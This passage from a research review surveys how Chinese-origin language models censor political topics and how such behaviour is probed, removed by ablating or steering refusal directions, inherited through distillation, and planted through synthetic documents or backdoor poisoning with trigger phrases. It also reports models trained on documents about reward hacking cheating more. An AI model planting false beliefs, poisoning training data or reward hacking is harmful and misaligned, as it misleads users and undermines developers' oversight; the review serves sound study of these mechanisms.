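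The ablations have two further limitations. Ablating a direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone cut refusals on Tiananmen from about 100% to zero, but ablating one computed from eight subjects together cut Qwen3-8B's overall refusal rate only from 23.6% to about 18%. No single political direction seems to control all the refusals. Frank had also chosen the strength of the Tiananmen intervention partly on the prompts used to evaluate it. A rerun with separate prompts was meant to fix this, and Frank considers the matter resolved, but the new prompts drew no refusals even without the intervention, so the rerun could not test whether the intervention removes them.

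### Whether models can recognise their own false answers

Casademunt and colleagues tested more directly whether models retain the knowledge. They took answers that two Qwen3 models had written about sensitive subjects and asked the same models whether each answer was false. When the researchers presented the answer as another model's work, both Qwen models did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, which answers these questions accurately. They could not have done this without having learned the facts.

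However, the model could have judged the answers by their style. Many of the false answers sound like government statements, and a model might label such a statement inaccurate without knowing the true account. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out answers on which their measures of accuracy disagreed.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they asked about the model's own last response, Qwen3-32B still did fairly well but wrongly confessed more often. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking confessed more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. So a user who asks a chatbot whether it was just honest may learn very little, even if the model can judge the same text correctly when it seems to come from elsewhere.

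The researchers also trained probes on statements unrelated to China, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to give accurate information and once after an instruction to give inaccurate information. These probes could also separate true from false answers about China. They did about as well as asking the model for the smaller model, and somewhat worse for the larger one. Style probably doesn't explain this result, because the wording was the same within each pair of training statements. But the researchers chose the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on censored answers, so this was not an entirely independent test of whether probes trained on unrelated statements work on those answers.

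*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the directions separating true from false in different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other, which explains why a probe trained on one task often fails on another. Researchers would therefore need to retest a probe that works on Qwen's answers about Tiananmen before relying on it for another model or subject.

The clearest evidence of retained knowledge comes from further training. In ten attempts at each question, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking stated 26% of the facts in the researchers' answer key. After training on general examples of honesty unrelated to the sensitive subjects, it stated 73%. The examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The remaining omissions could reflect either ignorance or suppression, since no method the researchers tried completely eliminated the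 false answers.

### Political refusals and safety refusals

Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a political restriction could use the same mechanism. Researchers can check this by comparing the political direction with the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

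Frank found cosines close to 0 in four of five models. In GLM-4-9B, the cosine reached 0.93 in the early layers with a narrow set of political prompts, but was only 0.16 with a broader set. The results also depend heavily on how many prompts are used to compute the safety direction. For Yi-1.5-9B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, eight pairs of prompts gave a cosine of 0.83, and 120 pairs gave 0.06.

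Directions at right angles can still affect the same behaviour. Frank reports that removing the safety direction from Qwen3-8B also weakened its political restrictions, although the cosine between the safety and political directions was only about 0.05. Later parts of the model can combine information from both directions, so the angle alone doesn't show that the two kinds of refusal are independent.

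Interventions give a more direct answer. García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, weakened political refusals in three Qwen3 models and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. ("Steering" in the title means adding or subtracting a direction, and has nothing to do with narrative steering.)

| Model | Political refusals, before | Political refusals, after | Harmful requests refused, before | Harmful requests refused, after |
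|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion parameters | 92% | 24% | 99% | 99% |
| 4 billion, with reasoning | 81% | 35% | 98% | 78% |
| 4 billion, without reasoning | 89% | 33% | 99% | 55% |

Only the large model kept the two kinds of refusal separate. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals similarly. That is plausible, but the large model also has a different architecture, and other versions of the intervention did reduce its safety refusals, to as low as 81%.

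The researchers' figures for political questions include answers that follow the official account or deflect the question, so they are much higher than a count of plain refusals would be. The researchers did not check whether the new answers were true, so Qwen3-8B's account of Pearl Harbor would have counted as a success.

García-Ferrero and colleagues also argue that refusal can't be a single direction because the ten largest numbers in their vector make up only 1.9% of its total size. But a single direction can be spread over many dimensions, as (0.6, 0.8) is spread over two. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence against a single direction. It allows up to five directions at once and finds that even these fail to capture refusal in general contexts in a Llama and a Qwen model.

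*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety occupy different regions inside a model. Adding the direction associated with either type makes the model refuse more, and the choice of direction affects the reason it gives. Researchers could use this to test which type a Chinese model's refusal about Tiananmen more closely resembles.

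### Where a refusal is decided

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the parts of a model that turn a recognised subject into a refusal, concentrating on attention heads, small units that carry information from one token to another. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. According to Frank, the signal that a subject is sensitive forms around layers 15 and 16. A head in layer 17, which Frank calls a gate, attends mainly to the sensitive word and picks up the signal. Heads in layers 22 and 23, which Frank calls amplifiers, then strengthen it.

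The main test swaps a single head's activations between two matched prompts, such as "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and the same question about the Berlin Wall. Frank measured how much less likely the start of the model's Berlin Wall answer was after the Tiananmen question than after the Berlin Wall question. Replacing the gate's activations on the Tiananmen question with those from the Berlin Wall question closed 1.1% of this gap. The reverse swap, on the Berlin Wall question, produced 0.3% of it.

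None of 10,000 random reassignments of the signs produced an effect as large, so the effect is real but tiny. It may also have little to do with refusal. An answer about the Berlin Wall is unlikely to follow a question about Tiananmen even in a model with no restrictions, so much of the gap must reflect the change of subject. Frank tested only ten of the heads this way.

Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads that Frank examined. In a small check, this reduced their contribution by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for randomly chosen heads at similar depths. Frank found the same order of gate and amplifiers in Phi-4-mini and in Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the test prompts were harmful requests. The arrangement therefore doesn't seem specific to Chinese censorship.

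The decision to refuse is spread across the network, at least in Phi-4-mini, and none of these heads turns it on or off alone. Two people judged the model's replies to 33 harmful requests without knowing which intervention had produced them. The unaltered model refused all 33. It refused 32 when Frank intervened on the gate alone, but only eight when the intervention covered ten heads in several layers.

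Qwen3-8B refused outright only nine of Frank's 120 political prompts, which covered 15 subjects with eight prompts each. It refused all eight about Tiananmen and one about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Three AI judges classified every answer about Hong Kong, the origins of COVID-19, the Cultural Revolution and the one-child policy as factual, and about half of those on Tibet and Falun Gong as steered. Subtracting more of the political direction steadily reduced the Tiananmen refusals to zero. Adding it to the matched prompts about other countries made the model refuse as many as 75% in some groups and none in others.

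The "only Tiananmen" result depends on what counts as a refusal, though. In another run on the 120 prompts, an automated check again found nine refusals, but one human rater counted 22 and another 44. The raters probably counted evasive answers as refusals, and they clearly disagreed about which ones.

Newer models also give researchers fewer refusals to study. In the Qwen line, refusals had fallen from 25% to zero by Qwen3.5, while steering rose. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) finds a similar shift in Qwen models that also read images, so Frank's result is less likely to be an artifact of the 16 questions he used.

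Frank's steering scores still depend on a single AI judge. When AI judges sorted another set of answers into eight categories, they agreed with a human rater 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 80% for a second human rater.

Reasoning models can also withhold an answer by skipping their written reasoning, which *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) calls "thought suppression". Cyberey and Evans studied three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. The models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of sensitive prompts about China, but on no more than about 5% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. When they refused a sensitive prompt, they had nearly always skipped their reasoning.

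The model often skipped its reasoning but still answered. The 7-billion-parameter model did this on 44% of the sensitive prompts, and its answers tended to follow the government's line. The kind of check Qiu and colleagues used on the full R1 would miss these cases, because there is no reasoning to compare with the answer.

Cyberey and Evans found a direction linked to the model skipping its reasoning and reversed it. The 7-billion-parameter model then reasoned again and explained that Tiananmen is a taboo subject because of political suppression and censorship, so it had the information. Their Taiwan example is harder to interpret. As they strengthened the intervention, the model moved from the official One-China position to calling the question complex, and finally to recognising Taiwan as an independent nation. Although an intervention can recover a fact that someone can check, it can't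 show which of these three positions is the model's "real" one.

### Features found by comparing two models

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided beforehand what to look for. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) instead used a program to find candidate differences between two models. A *crosscoder* is a small network that learns a long list of features and rebuilds both models' activations from a few of them at a time. Each feature is a direction with a more or less recognisable meaning. They reserved 5% of the list for each model, for features found only in that model, and trained the crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from web text and chatbot conversations.

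Researchers comparing Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Without intervention, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. They also found narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, the status of Hong Kong and the accusation that China traps poor countries in debt. Strengthening the main feature on prompts about other countries made Qwen write about the Chinese Communist Party, so the feature isn't a general one for propaganda.

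Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned a balanced answer into an assertion that the United States is superior, but weakening it produced no change that the researchers could interpret. Qwen's feature seems to affect its ordinary answers, because they improve without it, while Llama's may do little unless someone strengthens it. Finding a feature for a political attitude inside a model is therefore not evidence that the model expresses that attitude to users.

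A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, found another feature for alignment with the party, which behaved in the same way. But DeepSeek built its model on Qwen3-8B, so this does not independently confirm the first result. GPT-OSS-20B had a feature that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening that feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

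The main Qwen feature appeared in all five versions of the crosscoder the researchers trained. The American feature appeared in four, and the narrower Chinese features in two or three. Most of the features the method assigned to one model alone didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken picked out the political ones partly because earlier work had led them to expect something of the kind, so the discovery was not fully automatic.

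They also used the features that Llama and Qwen share to translate a direction for flattery from Llama into Qwen's coordinates, and it made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4-9B without translating it. Its cosine with GLM's own direction was 0.004, and refusals went from five to four out of 48. Frank takes this as a sign that each company's training builds the restriction differently. But nothing makes two separately trained models use their 4,096 numbers in the same order, so an untranslated direction would probably fail even if both models worked identically.

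Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether deliberate training or the underlying data produced the features, and their method works poorly for comparing a base model with its chat model. Frank's view that post-training leaves a model's knowledge in place fits well with the retained facts and with the gap that Haselhorst and colleagues found between Qwen2.5-7B and its base model. But Frank's experiments compare finished models with one another. The closest to a before-and-after test is a pair of Zhipu models that, according to Frank, share an architecture but differ in their post-training. On sensitive questions in Chinese, GLM-4-9B had an almost neutral steering score of 1.08, while GLM-Z1-9B, which Zhipu had trained further to reason, scored 3.75.

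## What a model inherits from data written by other models

Synthetic data can carry the political habits of the model that wrote it. If a developer has Qwen3 answer 100,000 questions and trains a new model on the answers, the new model learns from any answers about Taiwan as well as from the recipes and code. Developers call this *distillation*. The model that writes the answers is the *teacher*, and the model that learns from them is the *student*.

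### Why models write the training data

Models write answers faster and more cheaply than people do, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check the result. The American chip company NVIDIA, which also builds language models, describes its use of model-written data in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a paper on a model it trained on more than 18 million examples. For ordinary conversation, NVIDIA took questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 write the answers. The same models then played the user to extend the conversations. DeepSeek-R1 answered programming problems, and Qwen2.5 translated English examples into five other languages.

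Other companies' models can also affect training on preferences. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained one of its teacher models by comparing each of the teacher's answers with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. Gemma's answers were the standard the teacher had to beat, though no model was trained to copy them.

A model can learn from other models that its developers did not choose, through datasets that someone else generated. *EngGPT2* (2026) presents its model as "sovereign", but the developers trained it partly on an NVIDIA dataset written by Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. That dataset covers code, mathematics and general knowledge, so it may contain very little politics. Still, developers who want to be independent of foreign suppliers can end up with a model that learned partly from Chinese models.

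### What prompts and filters let through

The developer's choice of prompts determines which of the teacher's behaviors appear in the student's training data. A student trained only on answers to mathematics problems gets no examples of political refusals. If the prompts include sensitive questions, the student learns to predict the teacher's refusals and official accounts.

Developers then filter the answers, which can increase the share that contain narrative steering. Suppose a developer asks a teacher 100 questions about Chinese politics, and it refuses 30, follows the official account on 50 and answers 20 directly. If the developer deletes the refusals as unhelpful, 50 of the remaining 70 answers, or 71%, follow the official account. A student trained on these answers will rarely refuse, but it will have learned mostly from narrative steering.

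NVIDIA did look for political steering and found that some teacher models occasionally wrote answers that "promote nationalistic narratives", so it deleted examples containing phrases such as "our nation", "our party" or "our values". This filter catches only certain wordings. DeepSeek-R1's stock answer about Taiwan calls the island part of "China's sacred territory" but never uses the word "our", so the patterns that NVIDIA gives as examples would miss it.

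*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) removed every response that contained Chinese characters from its DeepSeek-V3.2 data. This filter would not remove the Chinese government's account of an event if it were written in English, but the data consisted of computing tasks, where politics rarely comes up.

### DeepSeek-R1 as a teacher

DeepSeek-R1 is a useful test of inheritance because its restrictions are strong and DeepSeek has released several models trained on its output. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) set out to collect questions that R1 restricts but other models answer. They started with 1,965 articles that China Digital Times had archived after censors deleted them, and used ChatGPT to help list 96 sensitive subjects. They had GPT-4o write 1,164 questions on these subjects and found many more in large collections of Reddit and Twitter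 posts.

The researchers then discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. This step was needed to remove dangerous requests that any company would want its model to decline. An older set of 1,156 questions about China contained many such requests, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of the set. Finally, the researchers kept only the questions that R1 restricted, which left about 10,030 in English.

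R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of these cases. In the rest, it steered the narrative by skipping its reasoning and giving a stock answer favourable to China.

To measure how consistent R1 was, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 restricted every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation.

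These rates are far higher than those Qiu and colleagues found with a keyword count, which could miss steering. Qiu and colleagues also asked R1 to comment on topics, while Naseh and colleagues asked it direct questions, and R1's behaviour seems to depend on the type of task. It showed no restriction when Naseh and colleagues had it summarise or translate censored articles.

R1 restricted 99.6% of the 10,030 questions in Chinese translation, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek may have emphasized some languages less in training. They had selected questions that were restricted in English, so the rates in other languages could only be the same or lower. But this selection can hardly explain the whole drop in Farsi, since R1 also restricted most of the new English questions, which were not selected this way.

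DeepSeek trained six smaller models, four starting from Qwen and two from Llama, on about 800,000 examples from R1. On the same 10,030 questions, these models refused or gave a stock answer only 0.15% to 0.30% of the time, mostly when asked about Tiananmen. Whether a model started from Qwen or Llama made little difference.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) suggests a reason. Its teacher models had a narrow habit of refusing whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this habit, though they did inherit general benchmark performance. Students inherited substantially more of the refusals when they trained on the teachers' probabilities for every possible next word, which also contain information about answers the teachers didn't write. R1's restriction is similarly narrow, so a student that sees few questions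 about China has little chance to learn it.

The evidence on R1's students conflicts. Cyberey and Evans found that three of these small models skipped their reasoning on most sensitive prompts. The choice of questions probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Naseh and colleagues used only questions that R1 itself restricted. A difference in chat format might explain it, if one format made the students write out their reasoning and the other did not.

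The 0.3% figure also leaves out any official account that a student wrote in its own words instead of copying a stock answer. Frank found heavy steering in a small DeepSeek model, so R1's students may steer much more often than that.

### How few examples a restriction needs

Naseh and colleagues also tested how many restricted answers a student model must be trained on to inherit the restriction. They added some of R1's answers about Taiwan to 1,000 examples of distilled reasoning, trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture, and asked the trained model 200 other questions about Taiwan.

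| Examples about Taiwan added | Test questions restricted |
|---|---|
| 10 stock answers, chosen at random | 82% |
| 10 stock answers, chosen for variety | 84.5% |
| 10 identical refusals | 98.5% |
| 30 stock answers, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Ten examples make up about 1% of the training set. The students also gave more restricted answers on other sensitive subjects and sometimes skipped their reasoning on science questions. Their scores on math and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these changes.

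The result may not hold for every student model. Haselhorst and colleagues found signs that Alibaba's post-training had already changed how Qwen2.5-7B handles sensitive questions about China. The added examples may have strengthened an existing restriction, and a model without one might need more examples.

A company could easily get so few examples from another model, even one that doesn't share the restriction. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used fraudulent accounts to have Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted to use these alternatives to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

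Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and used the same announcement to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It counted about 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek but did not say how many were political. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls this use of Claude "quite small". Such a small number is a good reason to doubt that Claude contributed much to DeepSeek's general abilities, but a weaker reason to doubt that it affected DeepSeek's political answers, since a few dozen examples might be enough to do that.

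### Moving a stated position

Small sets of generated examples also shift the positions a model states. *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used Llama3-70B to select political posts from Truth Social, a social network with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. The model then turned each post into an instruction and wrote two opposing answers. One instruction was a question about how the model made sure its sources were credible. In the right-leaning set, the preferred answer relied on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on the *New York Times* and the BBC.

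The right-leaning set had 2,800 such examples, and the left-leaning set had 2,300. Direct preference optimisation moved Llama3-8B in the intended direction with both sets, and the right-leaning set also moved Mistral-7B to the right. But the evaluation was limited to the Political Compass questionnaire and a handful of prompts, such as asking the model to describe its political ideology, which mainly show whether a model has learned a label. Even the labels were unreliable, since a Mistral model trained on left-leaning data called itself a libertarian.

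Llama3-70B wrote for both sides in this experiment, so the students' lean depended on which side the researchers asked it to write for. The data can be lopsided even when nobody asks for a particular side, as Ceron and colleagues found with Olmo 3's example answers.

Training a model in one language can change its political positions in others. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, used sentences from English-language party manifestos instead of generated text. They made 20,000 examples by asking whether the model agreed with each of 5,000 left-leaning and 5,000 right-leaning sentences, listing the two possible answers in both orders. They trained two small models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1, to always prefer either the left-leaning or the right-leaning response.

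Both models moved in the intended direction on most of eight policy issues. They moved about as far in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English, although all the training was in English. Training them toward the right had a larger effect because they started on the left. Weeber and colleagues report only one significant difference between languages after this training, in Llama's answers on the welfare state.

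The change was smaller in longer texts. When asked for opinionated summaries of political subjects, almost all the models still leaned left, though the lean was weakest in those trained toward the right. Part of the effect may therefore be specific to questions that ask a model to agree or disagree.

All five languages are also European and well represented online. Waight and colleagues found a gap between Chinese and English answers, and R1 had lower rates of restriction in Korean and Farsi. These results suggest that political behaviour transfers less completely between more distant languages.

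An ordinary questionnaire can miss positions that a model expresses only under narrow conditions. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, trained a model to favour redistribution only when a user both claimed a federal job and asked for a policy position. When a prompt met only one of these conditions, the model's views were unremarkable, so a tester who didn't claim to work for the government would have found nothing unusual.

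Comparing activations did give some warning. Prompts about social welfare and prompts that claimed a federal position both stood out, so an auditor could have guessed both parts of the condition. But the signal was weaker than for any of the other seven planted behaviours the researchers tested, and they had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the planted conditions.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

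In 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 restricted topics and built a set of 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Perplexity claimed that the new model was free of the restrictions and reasoned as well as the original.

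The test by Naseh and colleagues supports the claim about restrictions. R1 1776 gave no refusal or stock answer to any of their 10,030 questions. For 600 of the questions, they also compared the accuracy of its answers with that of the answers the original R1 gave after they bypassed its restriction. OpenAI's o3 judged the original model's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases, and GPT-4.1 did so in 58%.

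In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. GPT-4.1 marked both statements as false. Both errors tie him more closely to famous acts of resistance. Retraining that favours critical answers could encourage such embellishment, but a model can also invent these details when its training data contains little about a person.

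To check whether R1 1776 had a new slant, Naseh and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to compare its answers and the original R1's with those of o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answers as closer in 70% of comparisons. The researchers conclude that R1 1776 may have a bias of its own.

This is weak evidence of an anti-China slant. An answer can differ from an OpenAI model's because it is slanted, because it is wrong, or because it covers different facts. The judges also had to pick one of two answers, so the results don't show how accurate either model was. And the researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with their own method of getting answers from R1, which gave them an interest in the outcome. A better test would ask questions where the answer most hostile to China is false, and count how often each model gives that answer.

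### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments described so far, the political content was visible in the training data. A trait can sometimes pass to a student model through data that seems unrelated to it. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the standard experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and deleted any output that contained anything but numbers. They then trained a student on 10,000 of these lists. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes named cats more often than before training.

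One hypothesis is that words and numbers are entangled inside a model, so training that makes certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Two models with different weights would have different entanglements, which would fit the main condition on the effect. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) states that researchers have shown it to occur reliably only when the teacher and student start with the same weights.

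The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in its training and 13% without it. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models.

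Models can also pick up a trait from ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases of other texts, written by a teacher model that preferred dolphins. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to that preference, and by 18 points even when the texts contradicted it. Filtering the paraphrases for suspicious content would therefore not have helped.

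*Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to how companies use distillation. It trained student models on correct answers to science and mathematics questions, written by teacher models that handled harmful requests differently. Although the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals, the paper concluded that distillation can shift a student's behaviour.

Very little research has tested whether models inherit political views from data written by other models. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) used a teacher model that admired Ronald Reagan and filtered explicit mentions of him out of its data. It reports that such traits can pass even between different models. But a text can praise Reagan's policies without naming him, so a student model might have learned from visible political content that the filter missed.

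Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for most of the political behaviour that students inherit. R1's students started from Qwen and Llama models, so they did not share their teacher's starting weights, and neither did the NVIDIA models that learned from Qwen3's answers. Shared starting weights are more likely within one company, when a chat model writes training data for a new version built on the same base model. Even then, results from Nief and colleagues suggest that the effect would be weak or absent if the new version trains all of its weights. A company that wants to be sure can test the teacher's political answers before using its data, which also catches slants that a content filter would miss.

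## Documents planted to change what a model says

In 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have allowed the state to ban abortion. A company that wanted its chatbot to say the amendment passed could train it on questions about the vote with false answers. It could also write thousands of news reports, blog posts and textbook pages that treat the amendment's passage as fact, and train the model to predict their words. None of those pages would show a chatbot answering a question, but the chatbot might still repeat the claim when asked.

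*Planted documents* are texts that someone writes or spreads so that a model trained on them will adopt a claim or view. A developer can add them to its own training data, or have a model rewrite the data it already has. An outsider can only publish them and hope that developers collect them. State media in Chinese web data may have similar effects, though the governments behind it probably didn't plan to influence models.

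### How a developer writes the documents

*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that researchers, most of them at Anthropic, developed for safety research. One purpose was to replace a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with false information.

The researchers begin with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. For Kansas, this would include the margin of victory, the reactions and the consequences. They then list the key facts from this description. For each fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, plans several of each type, writes them, and revises them for realism and consistency. The researchers then train the target model to predict the text word by word, as in pretraining. They typically use 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

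Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but much worse when a question only touched on the claim's consequences. Writing a full set of documents for one claim cost about $80 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a smaller OpenAI model.

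Training on so many documents about one subject can make a model bring up that subject when it isn't relevant. A model that had learned a false story about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special tag. An outsider who puts many such documents on the web doesn't need to add ordinary pages, because the developer supplies them.

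### How firmly the claims hold

Wang and colleagues say a model believes a claim if it acts as though the claim were true in many situations. By this definition, a model can partly believe something. After training on documents about an invented law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the false law to solve physics problems, but it chose the true law when the researchers showed it descriptions of both and asked which was real. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* repeats some of these experiments and argues that the main difficulty is measurement, since models have collections of tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs.

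Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims in several ways, mostly on Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They told the model that someone had just trained it on a falsehood and that it should reason from first principles. They also had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim over four turns, and they trained probes on a smaller Llama model to tell the planted falsehoods from true statements.

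| Type of claim | Example | How well such claims held |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Withstood challenges, and the probes detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Withstood challenges, and the probes missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly withstood challenges, but the probes detected it |
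| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way when challenged |

When the researchers put a false claim in the system prompt instead, the model used it in its answers but often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar weakness even in a model trained to accept whatever facts its prompt contains.

Most political news is the type of claim that was easiest to plant. A false report of a recent protest or a minister's resignation is plausible, and little of a model's training data contradicts it. Models adopted the more plausible claims after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Training a model to deny a massacre that thousands of web pages describe would probably take many more.

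An auditor who has the model's weights may be able to detect the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models that had learned five false claims from documents, including the Kansas result, and found signs of the subject in their activations. But that training was concentrated on one subject, and the same documents scattered through a pretraining corpus would probably leave a fainter trace.

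### Whether documents can plant a political position

A model that wrongly reports the Kansas vote has learned a false political fact, but it does not necessarily support or oppose abortion. Slocum and colleagues did not test beliefs about what is right or desirable. An experiment about cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a political position.

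Researchers trained two copies of a Llama 3.1 base model, each on a different set of documents describing the model's own values. In one set, the model preferred certain cheeses because it valued affordable things. In the other, it preferred the same cheeses because it valued American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The copy trained on the American documents took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions, which the chats had never mentioned. The other copy preferred cheaper art, clothes and transport.

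The documents must have caused the difference between the two copies, since the fine-tuning was the same. But they had less effect when the researchers followed them with general chat training that left out the cheese. A researcher who compared the American copy before and after the cheese chats would have seen its political positions grow stronger, and could easily have concluded that post-training had created them. Researchers could make the same mistake with commercial models.

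The experiment used a small model, and its documents were explicitly about that model. This difference from ordinary political writing may matter a lot. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude cheats on its tasks but contained no examples of cheating. The models cheated more or less depending on what the documents said about Claude. A document that says "Claude supports open borders" could therefore influence Claude's positions more than an essay in favour of open borders, though none of these studies compared the two.

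Documents about the world seem to change a model's positions less. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* used documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment. Training on them changed what a model said when asked directly about these subjects, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on other tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations did affect another task, a test of gender bias. Example conversations may therefore work better than planted facts for a company that wants to change a model's politics.

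Later training can also weaken what the documents taught. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes mixed results from several groups. Some effects survived reinforcement learning, while others disappeared when developers trained the model to reason. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), about 56,000 documents presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws. They were meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from misbehaving in other ways too, but they didn't, even with about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for one claim.

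*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a planted concern for animals should survive because it doesn't conflict with the rest of a developer's training. By the same reasoning, a planted party preference should be easily lost in a model whose developer trains it to be even-handed. A preference for China's official positions might survive in a Chinese model, where later training favors the same positions.

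### 250 documents and a meaningless phrase

An outsider can't control what share of the training text their documents make up, so the number of documents they need matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The training text included planted documents in which a particular phrase was always followed by gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce gibberish.

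The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers had similar results with a phrase that made a model switch from English to German.

This does not mean that 250 articles could make a chatbot support Russia's annexation of Crimea. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training text, so no other document taught the model a different continuation. But a model learns about Crimea from a huge number of conflicting documents, and planted articles would have to compete with them. The attack also had no effect unless the phrase appeared, while a political campaign wants to influence answers to ordinary questions. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually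 weakened the language-switching attack, and they did not test whether any of their attacks would survive post-training.

*Layer of Truth* (2025) offers some evidence about claims that other training text contradicts. It continued the pretraining of models on text containing false statements, such as that ice hockey players use a ball. The models gave the false answer more often as the share of false text grew, and they tended to switch abruptly rather than gradually. But if the total amount of text stayed the same, a larger share also meant more false documents, so this result can't show whether the share or the number of false documents matters.

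### Comments on other people's websites

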